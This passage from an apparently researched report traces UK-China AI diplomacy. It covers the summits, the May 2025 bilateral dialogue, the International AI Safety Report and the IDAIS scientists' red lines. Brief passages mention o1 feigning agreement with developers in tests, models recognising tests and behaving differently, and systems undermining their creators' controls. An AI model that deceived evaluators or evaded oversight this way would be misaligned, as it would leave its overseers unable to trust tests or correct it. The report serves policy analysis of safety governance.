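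It is doubtful whether Zhipu kept its promise. The same November 2025 table records its safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. But *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, names Zhipu, MiniMax and a third Chinese company, 01.AI, among signatories that had not published one. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also stated that Zhipu had "no published framework". This later assessment is probably more reliable, since it agrees with METR and comes from the same organisation as the November 2025 table.

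METR's list of organisations that fell short also includes France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and an institute in the United Arab Emirates, so it does not support Liz Truss's warning about Chinese promises in particular. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks and then weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Poor compliance seems to be a weakness of voluntary promises in general. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only company head in the index who had signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

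### Paris: China signs and Britain refuses

France renamed the safety summit the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. At the end of the meeting, on 11 February 2025, China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but Britain and the United States did not. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later count of 64.

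The signatories set six priorities. They wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, trustworthy, sustainable and good for jobs, and they sought to avoid "market concentration" and strengthen international cooperation on governance. Much of this resembles China's Global AI Governance Initiative. China Daily linked the two, citing analysts who thought the American refusal to sign made the Initiative more relevant.

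China also sent a more senior representative than it had to Bletchley Park. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, attended as a special envoy, according to Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025). He said China was willing to work with other countries to protect security and share its achievements in AI, to build "a community with a shared future for mankind" (RTHK, 2025). That phrase is a standard slogan of Xi's foreign policy. China could sign the statement without changing any policy, and the absence of two Western powers from it made China look more cooperative.

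A British government spokesperson said Britain refused because the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security, HRD reported.

The complaint about governance is accurate, because the signatories promised "coordination in international governance" without settling who would coordinate what. But Britain had accepted similarly vague wording in the Bletchley Declaration.

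On security, Britain could hardly object to the Paris statement's omission of military AI. The statement covers only civil uses, but previous summits took the same approach, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which reproduces the text. Britain had better grounds for complaining about the statement's treatment of misuse and loss of control. In Seoul, ministers had named specific dangers and planned to bring proposals on thresholds to Paris. In the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there and promised more work on information integrity and transparency, but they set no thresholds for severe risk.

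Anthropic also saw this gap, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more focus and urgency. The objection also fitted Britain's shift towards security that month.

The statement's weak treatment of security does not fully explain why Britain refused to sign. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States through Five Eyes, all signed. They presumably had similar security concerns but did not think a weak statement would add to them. Britain could have signed and still pursued stricter rules elsewhere.

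Britain, like the United States, refused to sign, though apparently for almost the opposite reason. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, whereas Britain complained that the text did too little. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had received the wording by 7 February, before Vance spoke. If Britain had a similar draft, it had a few days to press for stronger language on security. Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States. The refusal is easier to explain that way than by the text alone, but this remains an inference about motive.

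### New Delhi: a text for almost everyone

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a few weeks after Starmer's visit to Beijing. Delegates expected the final text on a Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, 21 February, with American and Chinese support, according to Fortune (2026). Eighty-six countries, including Britain and China, and two international organisations initially endorsed it (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The total later rose to 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

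The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, which an Indian government release carried by ThePrint lists as follows:

- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital development
- resilient, efficient and innovative AI systems

The New Delhi declaration included priorities that China shares, especially wider access to AI resources and training. The endorsers also stressed respect for national sovereignty, which China emphasises in its Initiative. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), they declared that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity," a statement consistent with Sun Xiaobo's speeches.

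Britain's position had changed more. A year earlier it had rejected a text for lacking practical clarity, but it now endorsed one with no concrete commitments, only references to voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity (Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026)). The New Delhi text was also no stronger than the earlier one on national security. The obvious difference was that the United States had also endorsed it.

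Frontier risk had become a minor subject. Of the seven pillars, the closest to this subject is "secure and trusted AI", and the endorsers justified work on secure and robust systems as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". This treats security mainly as a way to get people to use AI, whereas ministers in Seoul had discussed models that might help someone make a biological weapon. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, approvingly describes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

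The hazards were becoming more concrete at about the same time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

The summit's theme was also awkward for China, which presents itself as a champion of developing countries' access to AI. Fortune found that many participants hoped middle powers could shape AI and stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. Some developing countries see Chinese companies as part of this concentration, which they want to avoid.

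### What the signatures have in common

The table includes the two Bletchley Park texts for comparison. "No" means that the government did not join the text, whether or not it was invited to.

| Document | Date | Subject | Britain | China | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bletchley testing statement | November 2023 | Government role in testing frontier models | Yes | No | None |
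| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity; joint safety science | Yes | No | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024, list extended February 2025 | Companies' safety frameworks and risk thresholds | Co-organised by the government | Not the government; Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Severe risks, thresholds and evaluations | Yes | No | None |
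| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Access to AI and its social and economic benefits | Yes | Yes | None |

None of these documents is binding, yet governments signed some and refused others. China stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and Britain turned down the Paris statement. Governments evidently think that signatures carry some political meaning.

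Neither of the two texts that both governments endorsed required them to do anything specific. At Bletchley Park, Britain and China agreed on what the dangers of AI were, but not on what to do about them. In New Delhi they agreed that AI should be trustworthy and widely beneficial, which hardly any government would dispute. The number of countries endorsing the main summit text rose from 28 to 86, but the New Delhi text was much less specific about what those countries feared or how they would respond.

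Britain and China differ most clearly in what they signed on testing. Britain joined every government text that dealt with evaluations in any detail, while China joined none. Zhipu's signature is a partial exception, but a company cannot commit the Chinese government to letting outsiders examine Chinese models.

The summits' change of theme from safety to action and impact probably made it easier for China to sign. France and India gave more attention than Britain had to capacity building and equal access, which China could promote without discussing who should inspect its companies. But China had also taken part when the theme was safety, endorsing the most safety-focused declaration of the series at Bletchley Park and sending officials to the safety discussions in Seoul. It avoided more specific plans for thresholds and testing, some of which like-minded countries had developed without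 it.

The change of theme made the summits less useful to Britain, which had started the series to deal with frontier risk. But Britain's record of endorsements matches American policy better than it matches the change of theme. Britain and the United States made the same choice on all six government texts in the table, and Britain endorsed the New Delhi text even though it gave frontier risk even less attention than before.

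### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Swiss government's two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*). Safety is therefore more prominent than it was in New Delhi, although "safe use" could cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to loss of control.

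Switzerland's published plans for the Geneva summit do not include a guest list, but Britain and China will probably both go, as they have taken part in every summit so far. The venue should suit Beijing, because the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual event organised by a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union. The Geneva summit comes five months before the G20 summit in Manchester, so it would give Britain an early chance to find out whether China will accept anything more specific on frontier risk than it did in New Delhi.

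## The bilateral government dialogue, 2024 to 2026

On 20 May 2025 British and Chinese officials met in Beijing for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Labour ministers had spent the previous seven months reopening other channels to China. Britain does not appear to have published its own account of the talks, and neither government seems to have confirmed a second meeting.

### From Lammy's visit to the Strategic Dialogue

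David Lammy, then foreign secretary, arrived in Beijing on 18 October 2024. That day, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise AI safety, arguing that it was one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests matched. Neither country wants terrorists to use a model to make a biological weapon, or a system inside its armed forces or power grid to deceive its developers. The paper's example was o1, a model OpenAI had released the month before. It carried a "medium" risk of helping people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and in tests it had sometimes feigned agreement with its developers' goals.

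Singer also thought that Chinese leaders had begun to take these risks seriously. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had urged measures to prevent loss of human control. A Communist Party decision on long-term policy had called for a body to oversee AI safety, and linked the subject to public security and national security. That link makes the evidence more ambiguous than Singer allows, because *anquan* is a broad term and the party may have been thinking partly of censorship. Singer did see censorship as a problem, and cited China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect socialist values as one reason Britain should not engage on every AI issue.

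He proposed three steps, which he took from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

- Governments would agree on how to convene their AI safety authorities in an emergency, and on minimum preparations for one.
- A "safety assurance framework" would stop developers from continuing with models that reached certain levels of risk.
- Both countries would fund independent research into ways of verifying developers' own safety tests.

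Singer argued that these steps were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal Britain's. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about leaks, at least for the first step, because two governments can agree whom to call in an emergency without discussing how a model works. Verification research is harder to separate from technical knowledge. Singer wanted Britain to vet any technical exchange beforehand and thought it had the expertise to do so.

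Lammy raised AI, according to the UK government's published summary of the meeting. That summary, *Readout*, listed "the safe use of AI" as an area of cooperation, along with the green transition, development and global health. Xinhua's *Chinese FM holds talks with British foreign secretary* (2024) said Lammy spoke of "technology" and Wang of "science and technology", but did not mention AI. But Wang also agreed to "fully restore dialogue and cooperation mechanisms" between the two countries. This was probably more useful for AI than a mention in Xinhua's account would have been, because it cleared the way for Chinese ministries to hold talks with their British counterparts.

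A month later Keir Starmer met Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Brazil. They discussed trade, investment, health, education and climate, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2024), which does not mention AI. They also agreed that Rachel Reeves, the chancellor of the exchequer, should visit Beijing.

Reeves went to China in January 2025 for the Economic and Financial Dialogue with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN headlined its report *China, UK reach 69 win-win outcomes at economic and financial dialogue* (2025). The UK government's fact sheet, *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025), also recorded disagreements, including over human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine, and a need for better channels to talk candidly about national and economic security.

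Three days after the dialogue, Lord St John of Bletso asked in the House of Lords which bilateral agreements on AI governance the two countries were discussing. Lord Livermore, the Treasury minister taking questions, said it was the first question he could not answer (Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Debate* (2025)). Two weeks later, after an update from Treasury and technology officials, he wrote to Lord St John describing AISI's links with other countries' safety institutes, its agreement with its American counterpart, and Britain's work through the G7, the G20 and the UN (Livermore, 2025). He named no arrangement with China, presumably because there was none.

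British and Chinese officials already had some informal contact. Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that her officials had maintained "regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety issues" since the Bletchley Park summit (Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025)). She did not say who was involved or what they discussed. Her answer suggests that the Beijing talks grew out of working relations between officials that had continued through a change of government in Britain.

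Lammy and Wang met again in London on 13 February 2025, two days after China signed the Paris summit's statement and Britain refused to. They met for the Strategic Dialogue, the two foreign ministers' regular meeting, which had last taken place in 2018, before relations soured, according to Alliance News' *UK and China revive stalled talks during foreign ministers' meeting* (2025). This time the Chinese side mentioned AI. CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025) reported an agreement to cooperate more on AI, energy, technology and climate change.

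Starmer joined one of Wang's meetings during the visit. He listed AI among the areas "ripe" for collaboration, together with trade, investment, clean energy and climate change, according to the China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue* (2025). Four months earlier Britain had spoken of the *safe use* of AI, but the February list left out the word "safe" and placed AI among sectors in which companies hope to do business.

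The foreign ministers also agreed on a programme of ministerial visits, including a trip to China for a meeting on innovation. CGTN identified the visitor as the minister for science, research and innovation, and CBBC as the more senior secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. Neither linked the trip to AI. The science ministries' clearest role in AI talks came in May, when both sent officials to Beijing.

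### The AI dialogue of 20 May 2025

A few days before those talks, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, told a forum of entrepreneurs that international cooperation on AI was urgent and that risks needed testing and assessment. He also complained that British critics of such cooperation "overstretch the concept of national security" and try to disrupt scientific exchanges between the two countries (China Daily (2025)).

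The main official source for the talks is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a readout of two paragraphs. It gives these participants:

| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chair | Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control | Chris Jones, director of international science and technology at the Foreign Office |
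| Other bodies | National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration of China (internet regulation) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office; Department for Business and Trade; British Embassy |

Both delegations came mainly from bodies responsible for the economy and civilian technology. The list includes no defence ministry, police force or intelligence agency. AISI is not named either, but it was then part of the science department, so its staff could have attended as part of that department's delegation.

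China may have chosen an arms-control official to lead such a civilian group because Sun's department was responsible for AI diplomacy as a whole. By July 2026 he was the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, answering journalists' questions about China's governance proposals at an event for the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026)). His career suggests that China sent its most relevant diplomat. The choice could also mean that the ministry regards AI as a matter of international security, to be negotiated like weapons, but the readout contains nothing on military AI.

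The officials exchanged views on the opportunities and challenges of AI and on their own policies. According to the Chinese ministry, they then agreed on the following points:

- Both sides supported further exchanges, mutual learning and "practical cooperation" for the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI in the two countries.
- They would maintain communication and coordination on global AI governance.
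- They would advance the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024.
- They would help developing countries with capacity building.
- They would ensure that AI develops for the good and benefit of all.

Only the first point concerns the two countries themselves, and the ministry named no project that would count as practical cooperation. The promise to coordinate on global governance could be useful if officials compared positions before summits or UN votes, but it has no timetable. The UN and capacity building were established Chinese priorities, which Britain could easily accept because it had already endorsed language on developing countries at Bletchley Park.

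The readout includes none of Singer's three steps, no mention of frontier AI, model testing or loss of control, and no date for another meeting. One should not expect too much of a first meeting, and officials who have met once can call each other more easily after an accident. But that benefit fades if they do not meet again and people move to other jobs.

AI Safety in China (2025), the newsletter of the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, called the talks the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the two countries. It said frontier safety might have been on the agenda, given Britain's long interest in it. Concordia AI could not confirm this because the Chinese readout was so short and Britain had not released one.

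The word "safe" in the readout is ambiguous, since Chinese documents that spring used the idea very broadly. In April China had finalised its first national standards on the security of generative AI, which list 31 risks in categories that include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. According to AI Safety in China, an early technical document for the standards had also referred to deception, self-replication and the ability to help make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters removed this. On 12 May the government published a white paper on national security that called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI safety but named no specific AI risks.

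Britain's aims for the meeting are unclear. It seems never to have published a readout, and there is no sign that ministers answered a parliamentary question about the talks. When an MP asked the Foreign Office to publish its senior contacts with China, the minister Seema Malhotra replied in October 2025 that details of ministers' meetings were publicly available, but that Britain did not publish details of all contact between officials, for "practical and policy development reasons" (Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025)). Jones was an official, so the AI dialogue fell into the second category.

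The row over Sunak's invitation to China may have given ministers another reason to keep quiet. Their silence meant that MPs and the public could read only China's version of what Britain had agreed to, and could not tell whether British officials had pressed for anything on frontier risk.

### The unconfirmed second round

The only sign of another meeting is an article from the regulatory news service MLex, *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). It is dated 20 May 2026 and describes talks in Beijing "on Wednesday". The weekday matches the year, since 20 May was a Wednesday in 2026 and a Tuesday in 2025.

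MLex's summary otherwise matches the 2025 meeting, with the same co-chairs in the same posts, the same four Chinese bodies, the same British departments and the same conclusions. The Chinese ministry dated its statement 20 May 2025, and Sun Ye's CGTN report, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (2025), placed the meeting on a Tuesday.

The timing is also odd. MLex posted its summary at 04:37 GMT, so the ministry would have had to publish its statement by 12:37 Beijing time on the day of the talks. In 2025 the ministry's English version appeared five minutes before midnight.

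The two governments held high-level talks less than two weeks after the supposed second round, which does not appear in the Chinese accounts of those talks. MLex probably found the 2025 statement a year late, mistook it for a new one and worked out the weekday from the calendar. This is a guess, but a second round with the same participants on the same date a year later would be a strange coincidence. Unless one of the governments confirms the second round, the record contains only one meeting.

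### Visits and calls after the AI dialogue

Higher-level political contacts continued, mostly on other subjects. In September 2025 Britain's business secretary met He Lifeng in China and co-chaired talks on trade and industrial cooperation (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2025)). His counterpart in the industrial talks, Li Lecheng, heads the ministry that guided Chinese companies' domestic AI safety commitments. The government's answer to Parliament listed the meetings but not their agendas, so it is unclear whether AI came up.

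Starmer's visit in January 2026 was the best opportunity to give the AI dialogue political weight, but neither British readout of his meetings with Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang mentions AI. He took a delegation of nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations, and spoke with Xi about growth, prosperity and cooperation on "areas of mutual interest" (UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026)). He discussed with Li a partnership to help British service companies expand in China, and affirmed his "unequivocal commitment" to Britain's national security (UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026)).

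The Chinese list of results has no AI item either. In the China Daily article *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes*, Zhang (2026) counted 12 intergovernmental documents on subjects such as trade, food, culture and law enforcement. The two governments also promised new rounds of their regular dialogues within the year. Zhang gave the strategic, economic and trade talks as examples but did not mention the AI dialogue.

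The two governments also agreed to resume a high-level security dialogue, which could still affect AI. Zhang listed it without giving a date, an agenda or the officials who would lead it, and there is no public evidence so far that AI is on its agenda. Officials there could discuss criminals or terrorists misusing AI, and might be better placed to do so than the economic ministries that held most of the seats in May 2025. But it would be an awkward place to start, because British security officials see the Chinese state itself as a leading cyber threat.

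Yvette Cooper, who had succeeded Lammy as foreign secretary, held the next Strategic Dialogue with Wang in Beijing on 2 June 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), she said that Britain was willing to deepen cooperation in "trade, finance, energy, artificial intelligence, climate change and other fields". In the same readout, Wang asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly and to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way". He did not mention AI, but his complaint covers many of the restrictions that affect AI companies and researchers. Zheng had said something similar in London a year before.

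Apparently on the same trip, Cooper joined a discussion about AI in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. One Chinese participant, Shaoshan Liu, directs work on robots and other AI-controlled machines at a research institute in the city. Liu (2026) argued in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* that AI was no longer only a technological race, because countries also needed institutions and standards to bring intelligent machines into society. He saw Britain's strengths in science, law and governance, and China's in manufacturing, robotics and the large-scale use of AI. That division of labour would flatter both countries and give Britain a part in writing rules for products that China makes, which Chinese officials have never offered. Liu does not speak for the government, and an opinion article by one guest is weak evidence of what Cooper wanted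 from the discussion.

Cooper left the Foreign Office when Burnham took over in July. Burnham's only publicly known conversation with Xi in his first weeks was a phone call on 8 September, which Burnham requested, according to the Chinese summary. Xi called both countries "major technology powers" and named technology, education, healthcare and finance as fields for joint work. He also asked Burnham to protect Chinese investors, probably because Britain had nationalised Chinese-owned British Steel. Neither leader mentions AI in the passages of the two summaries that The Straits Times carried.

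Burnham had also complicated any return to the 2025 format by breaking up the science department. China also needed Britain less as a channel to the West. In 2025, Concordia AI had suggested that the British dialogue might be an important channel while talks between Beijing and Washington appeared to have stalled, but in May 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold their own AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

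### The readouts side by side

The table shows what each side reported. The British entry for February 2025 is based on the business council's summary of remarks by Starmer and Lammy, and the Chinese entry for January 2026 is based on China Daily's list of results.

| Meeting | British account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lammy and Wang, October 2024 | "Safe use of AI"; concerns over Ukraine, Xinjiang and Hong Kong | Science and technology; non-interference in Taiwan and Hong Kong |
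| Strategic Dialogue, February 2025 | AI as an area for collaboration; concerns over Ukraine, Hong Kong and sanctions on MPs | Cooperation on AI, energy, cybersecurity and global governance |
| AI dialogue, May 2025 | No known readout | AI policies, global AI governance and capacity building |
| Starmer's visit, January 2026 | No mention of AI; commitment to national security | No AI item; high-level security dialogue to resume |
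| Xi and Burnham, September 2026 | Economic growth; concerns over domestic security, Ukraine and human rights | Technology and finance; rights of Chinese investors |

Only the Chinese account of May 2025 clearly covers AI governance, in the sense of rules and international coordination. The other accounts either list AI among industries or fields for cooperation or do not mention it. The British readouts came closest to governance in October 2024, with a phrase about safe use that Starmer's readouts did not repeat.

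AI came up when foreign ministers or their officials met, but not in the published results of leaders' meetings. One reason may be that leaders want results they can announce, such as a lower whisky tariff, and the AI dialogue had produced none. Starmer may also have expected criticism at home for even a modest AI agreement with China. Without the leaders' backing, officials had little authority to go beyond general principles.

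In the accounts of the two Strategic Dialogues, the only individuals who mention AI are British: Starmer in 2025 and Cooper in 2026. This may mean that Britain was keener on the subject than China, but the Chinese ministry chose which of Cooper's remarks to report. A British minister's promise to cooperate on AI suits Beijing's argument that British restrictions go too far. If Cooper also spoke about dangerous capabilities or the theft of technology, the Chinese readout would probably have left it out.

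The two governments also raised different complaints about security. British ministers brought up Russia's war and domestic security, while Wang and Zheng objected that Britain applied the idea of national security too widely. China's white paper of May 2025 made the same objection, but it also placed AI within a concept of security that spans more than 20 fields, as AI Safety in China noted. Each government reserves the right to treat AI as a national security matter at home, and China asks Britain to do so less. The officials who met in Beijing could not have settled that dispute, because it concerns investment, research and espionage as much as AI. They could have discussed a narrower matter, such as whom to call after a serious accident, but neither government has said that they did.

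## Scientific exchange and the testing of AI models

Chinese and Western scientists have met far more regularly than British and Chinese officials. They have worked on an international report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park, and since October 2023 a group of them has held five meetings on extreme risks from AI. The bodies that test models have much less contact with each other. When AISI tested leading Chinese models in July 2026, it worked alone or with an American partner, apparently without a Chinese one.

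### The International AI Safety Report

At the end of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on what scientists knew about frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) limited his team to summarising existing research, without adding any of its own or recommending policies. The countries at the summit, including China, would send representatives to an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

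An interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government's list of the report's expert advisory panel members identifies China's nominee as Yi Zeng, who had signed the scientists' statement at Ditchley Park. Panel members were supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which gave Zeng a reason to present them to Chinese officials.

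Other Chinese experts worked on the latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was among the writers. AISI shares the report's secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, so AISI staff and Chinese experts contribute to the same document. This may be their most regular contact.

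Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but no Chinese developer did. As a result, the report is probably less well informed about how Chinese companies test their models. The published list of governments that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, which is unusual for a project that Britain started.

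Several findings matter to both governments. In 2025, multiple companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Developers' security analyses indicated that malicious actors and "state-associated groups" were using AI in cyber operations. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, cites an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

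Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test and may then behave differently. A government could therefore report in good faith that a model was safe and be wrong. Any agreement between Britain and China to exchange test results would have this problem.

China's participation does not bind it to anything. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers decided the content. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so nobody can cite it as proof that Beijing accepts a particular finding. This is probably one reason China can take part so easily. There is still a modest benefit, because if the two governments ever discuss thresholds for dangerous capabilities, they can start from evidence that Chinese scientists have already reviewed. Bengio thinks that efforts to reduce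 the risks are lagging, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks from frontier AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, to complement broader work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. The change suits Britain, which has focused on frontier risk since Bletchley Park, more than China, which prefers a wider agenda.

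### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists have been able to make firmer proposals in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 talks. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, just before the Bletchley Park summit. IDAIS (2023) called for compulsory registration of powerful models and independent audits, and asked governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, among the signatories.

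The group met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and proposed five red lines for AI systems. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they are:

- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
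- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Some of these rules are easier to check than others. A tester can find out whether a model copies itself or completes an attack on a simulated network. Testing for an "undue" increase in power or a "substantial" contribution to a weapon would first require defining those terms. The rule on deception protects the tests, since a model that can mislead its examiners could hide its other abilities.

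To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met international standards. Both governments would find this market-access condition difficult, because Britain has no general AI statute to audit and China already objects to what it sees as coercive trade measures.

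The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Toby Ord and Robert Trager of Oxford University. Zhang Peng signed two months before his company, Zhipu, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* gives a total of 24 people, including British government officials, but IDAIS's own list of 24 contains no such officials.

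In Venice that September, the scientists discussed what governments should do in an emergency. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals, on emergencies, safety assurance and verification, and Scott Singer's proposals to David Lammy the following month match them. The emergency arrangements would include "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response. Developers of models above certain thresholds would have to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. The scientists asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities.

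The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt with deception by AI systems. The participants argued that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that an international body would help to verify. Two signatories worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The academy had published the domestic safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024, so its staff knew both what the scientists proposed and what the companies had been willing to accept.

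IDAIS returned to Britain in April 2026 for a three-day meeting at the Royal Society in London (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). The scientists warned that, within a year, non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought biological misuse would soon follow. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they asked states to commit to coordinated prevention, with better protection for critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on frontier models and more testing capacity.

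Chinese officials have at least listened to the scientists. On the second day in Beijing, the participants presented the red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. FAR.AI is a research organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so this is a participant's account. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with government officials. Tsinghua's account of the London meeting does not mention a similar session with British officials.

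It is harder to show that the dialogues changed policy. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American research institute MIRI, quotes Xi in July 2026 on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also includes a warning about threats from frontier AI to critical infrastructure, three months after the scientists gave a similar one in London. But China had called for human control of AI before the first dialogue, and powerful new models had alarmed governments in many countries that spring. Chinese leaders may have been responding to those models rather than to the dialogues.

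The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not sign, is probably the government text closest to the Beijing red lines, since it also covers the risks of weapons, deception and self-copying. The dialogues show that prominent Chinese experts, including some with official connections, will support specific limits on AI, but not that the Chinese government will.

### The testing bodies

AISI's specialists give a model tasks that would be dangerous if it did them for a malicious user, measure how much of each task it can complete, and check whether safeguards stop it. The institute has also released Inspect, a software framework that other testers can use.

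AISI's access to unreleased American models depends on the US government as well as the companies. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving AISI early access, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Britain therefore has a strong reason to avoid any exchange with China that might make American officials or companies doubt AISI's discretion.

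CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions, whereas AISI is a single government institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers CnAISDA's creation a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. In Carnegie's view, it also shows how ideas about AI safety can spread from one political system to another and take a different form there. The association, whose name includes both "safety" and "development", has to fit its safety work into a domestic agenda focused on development.

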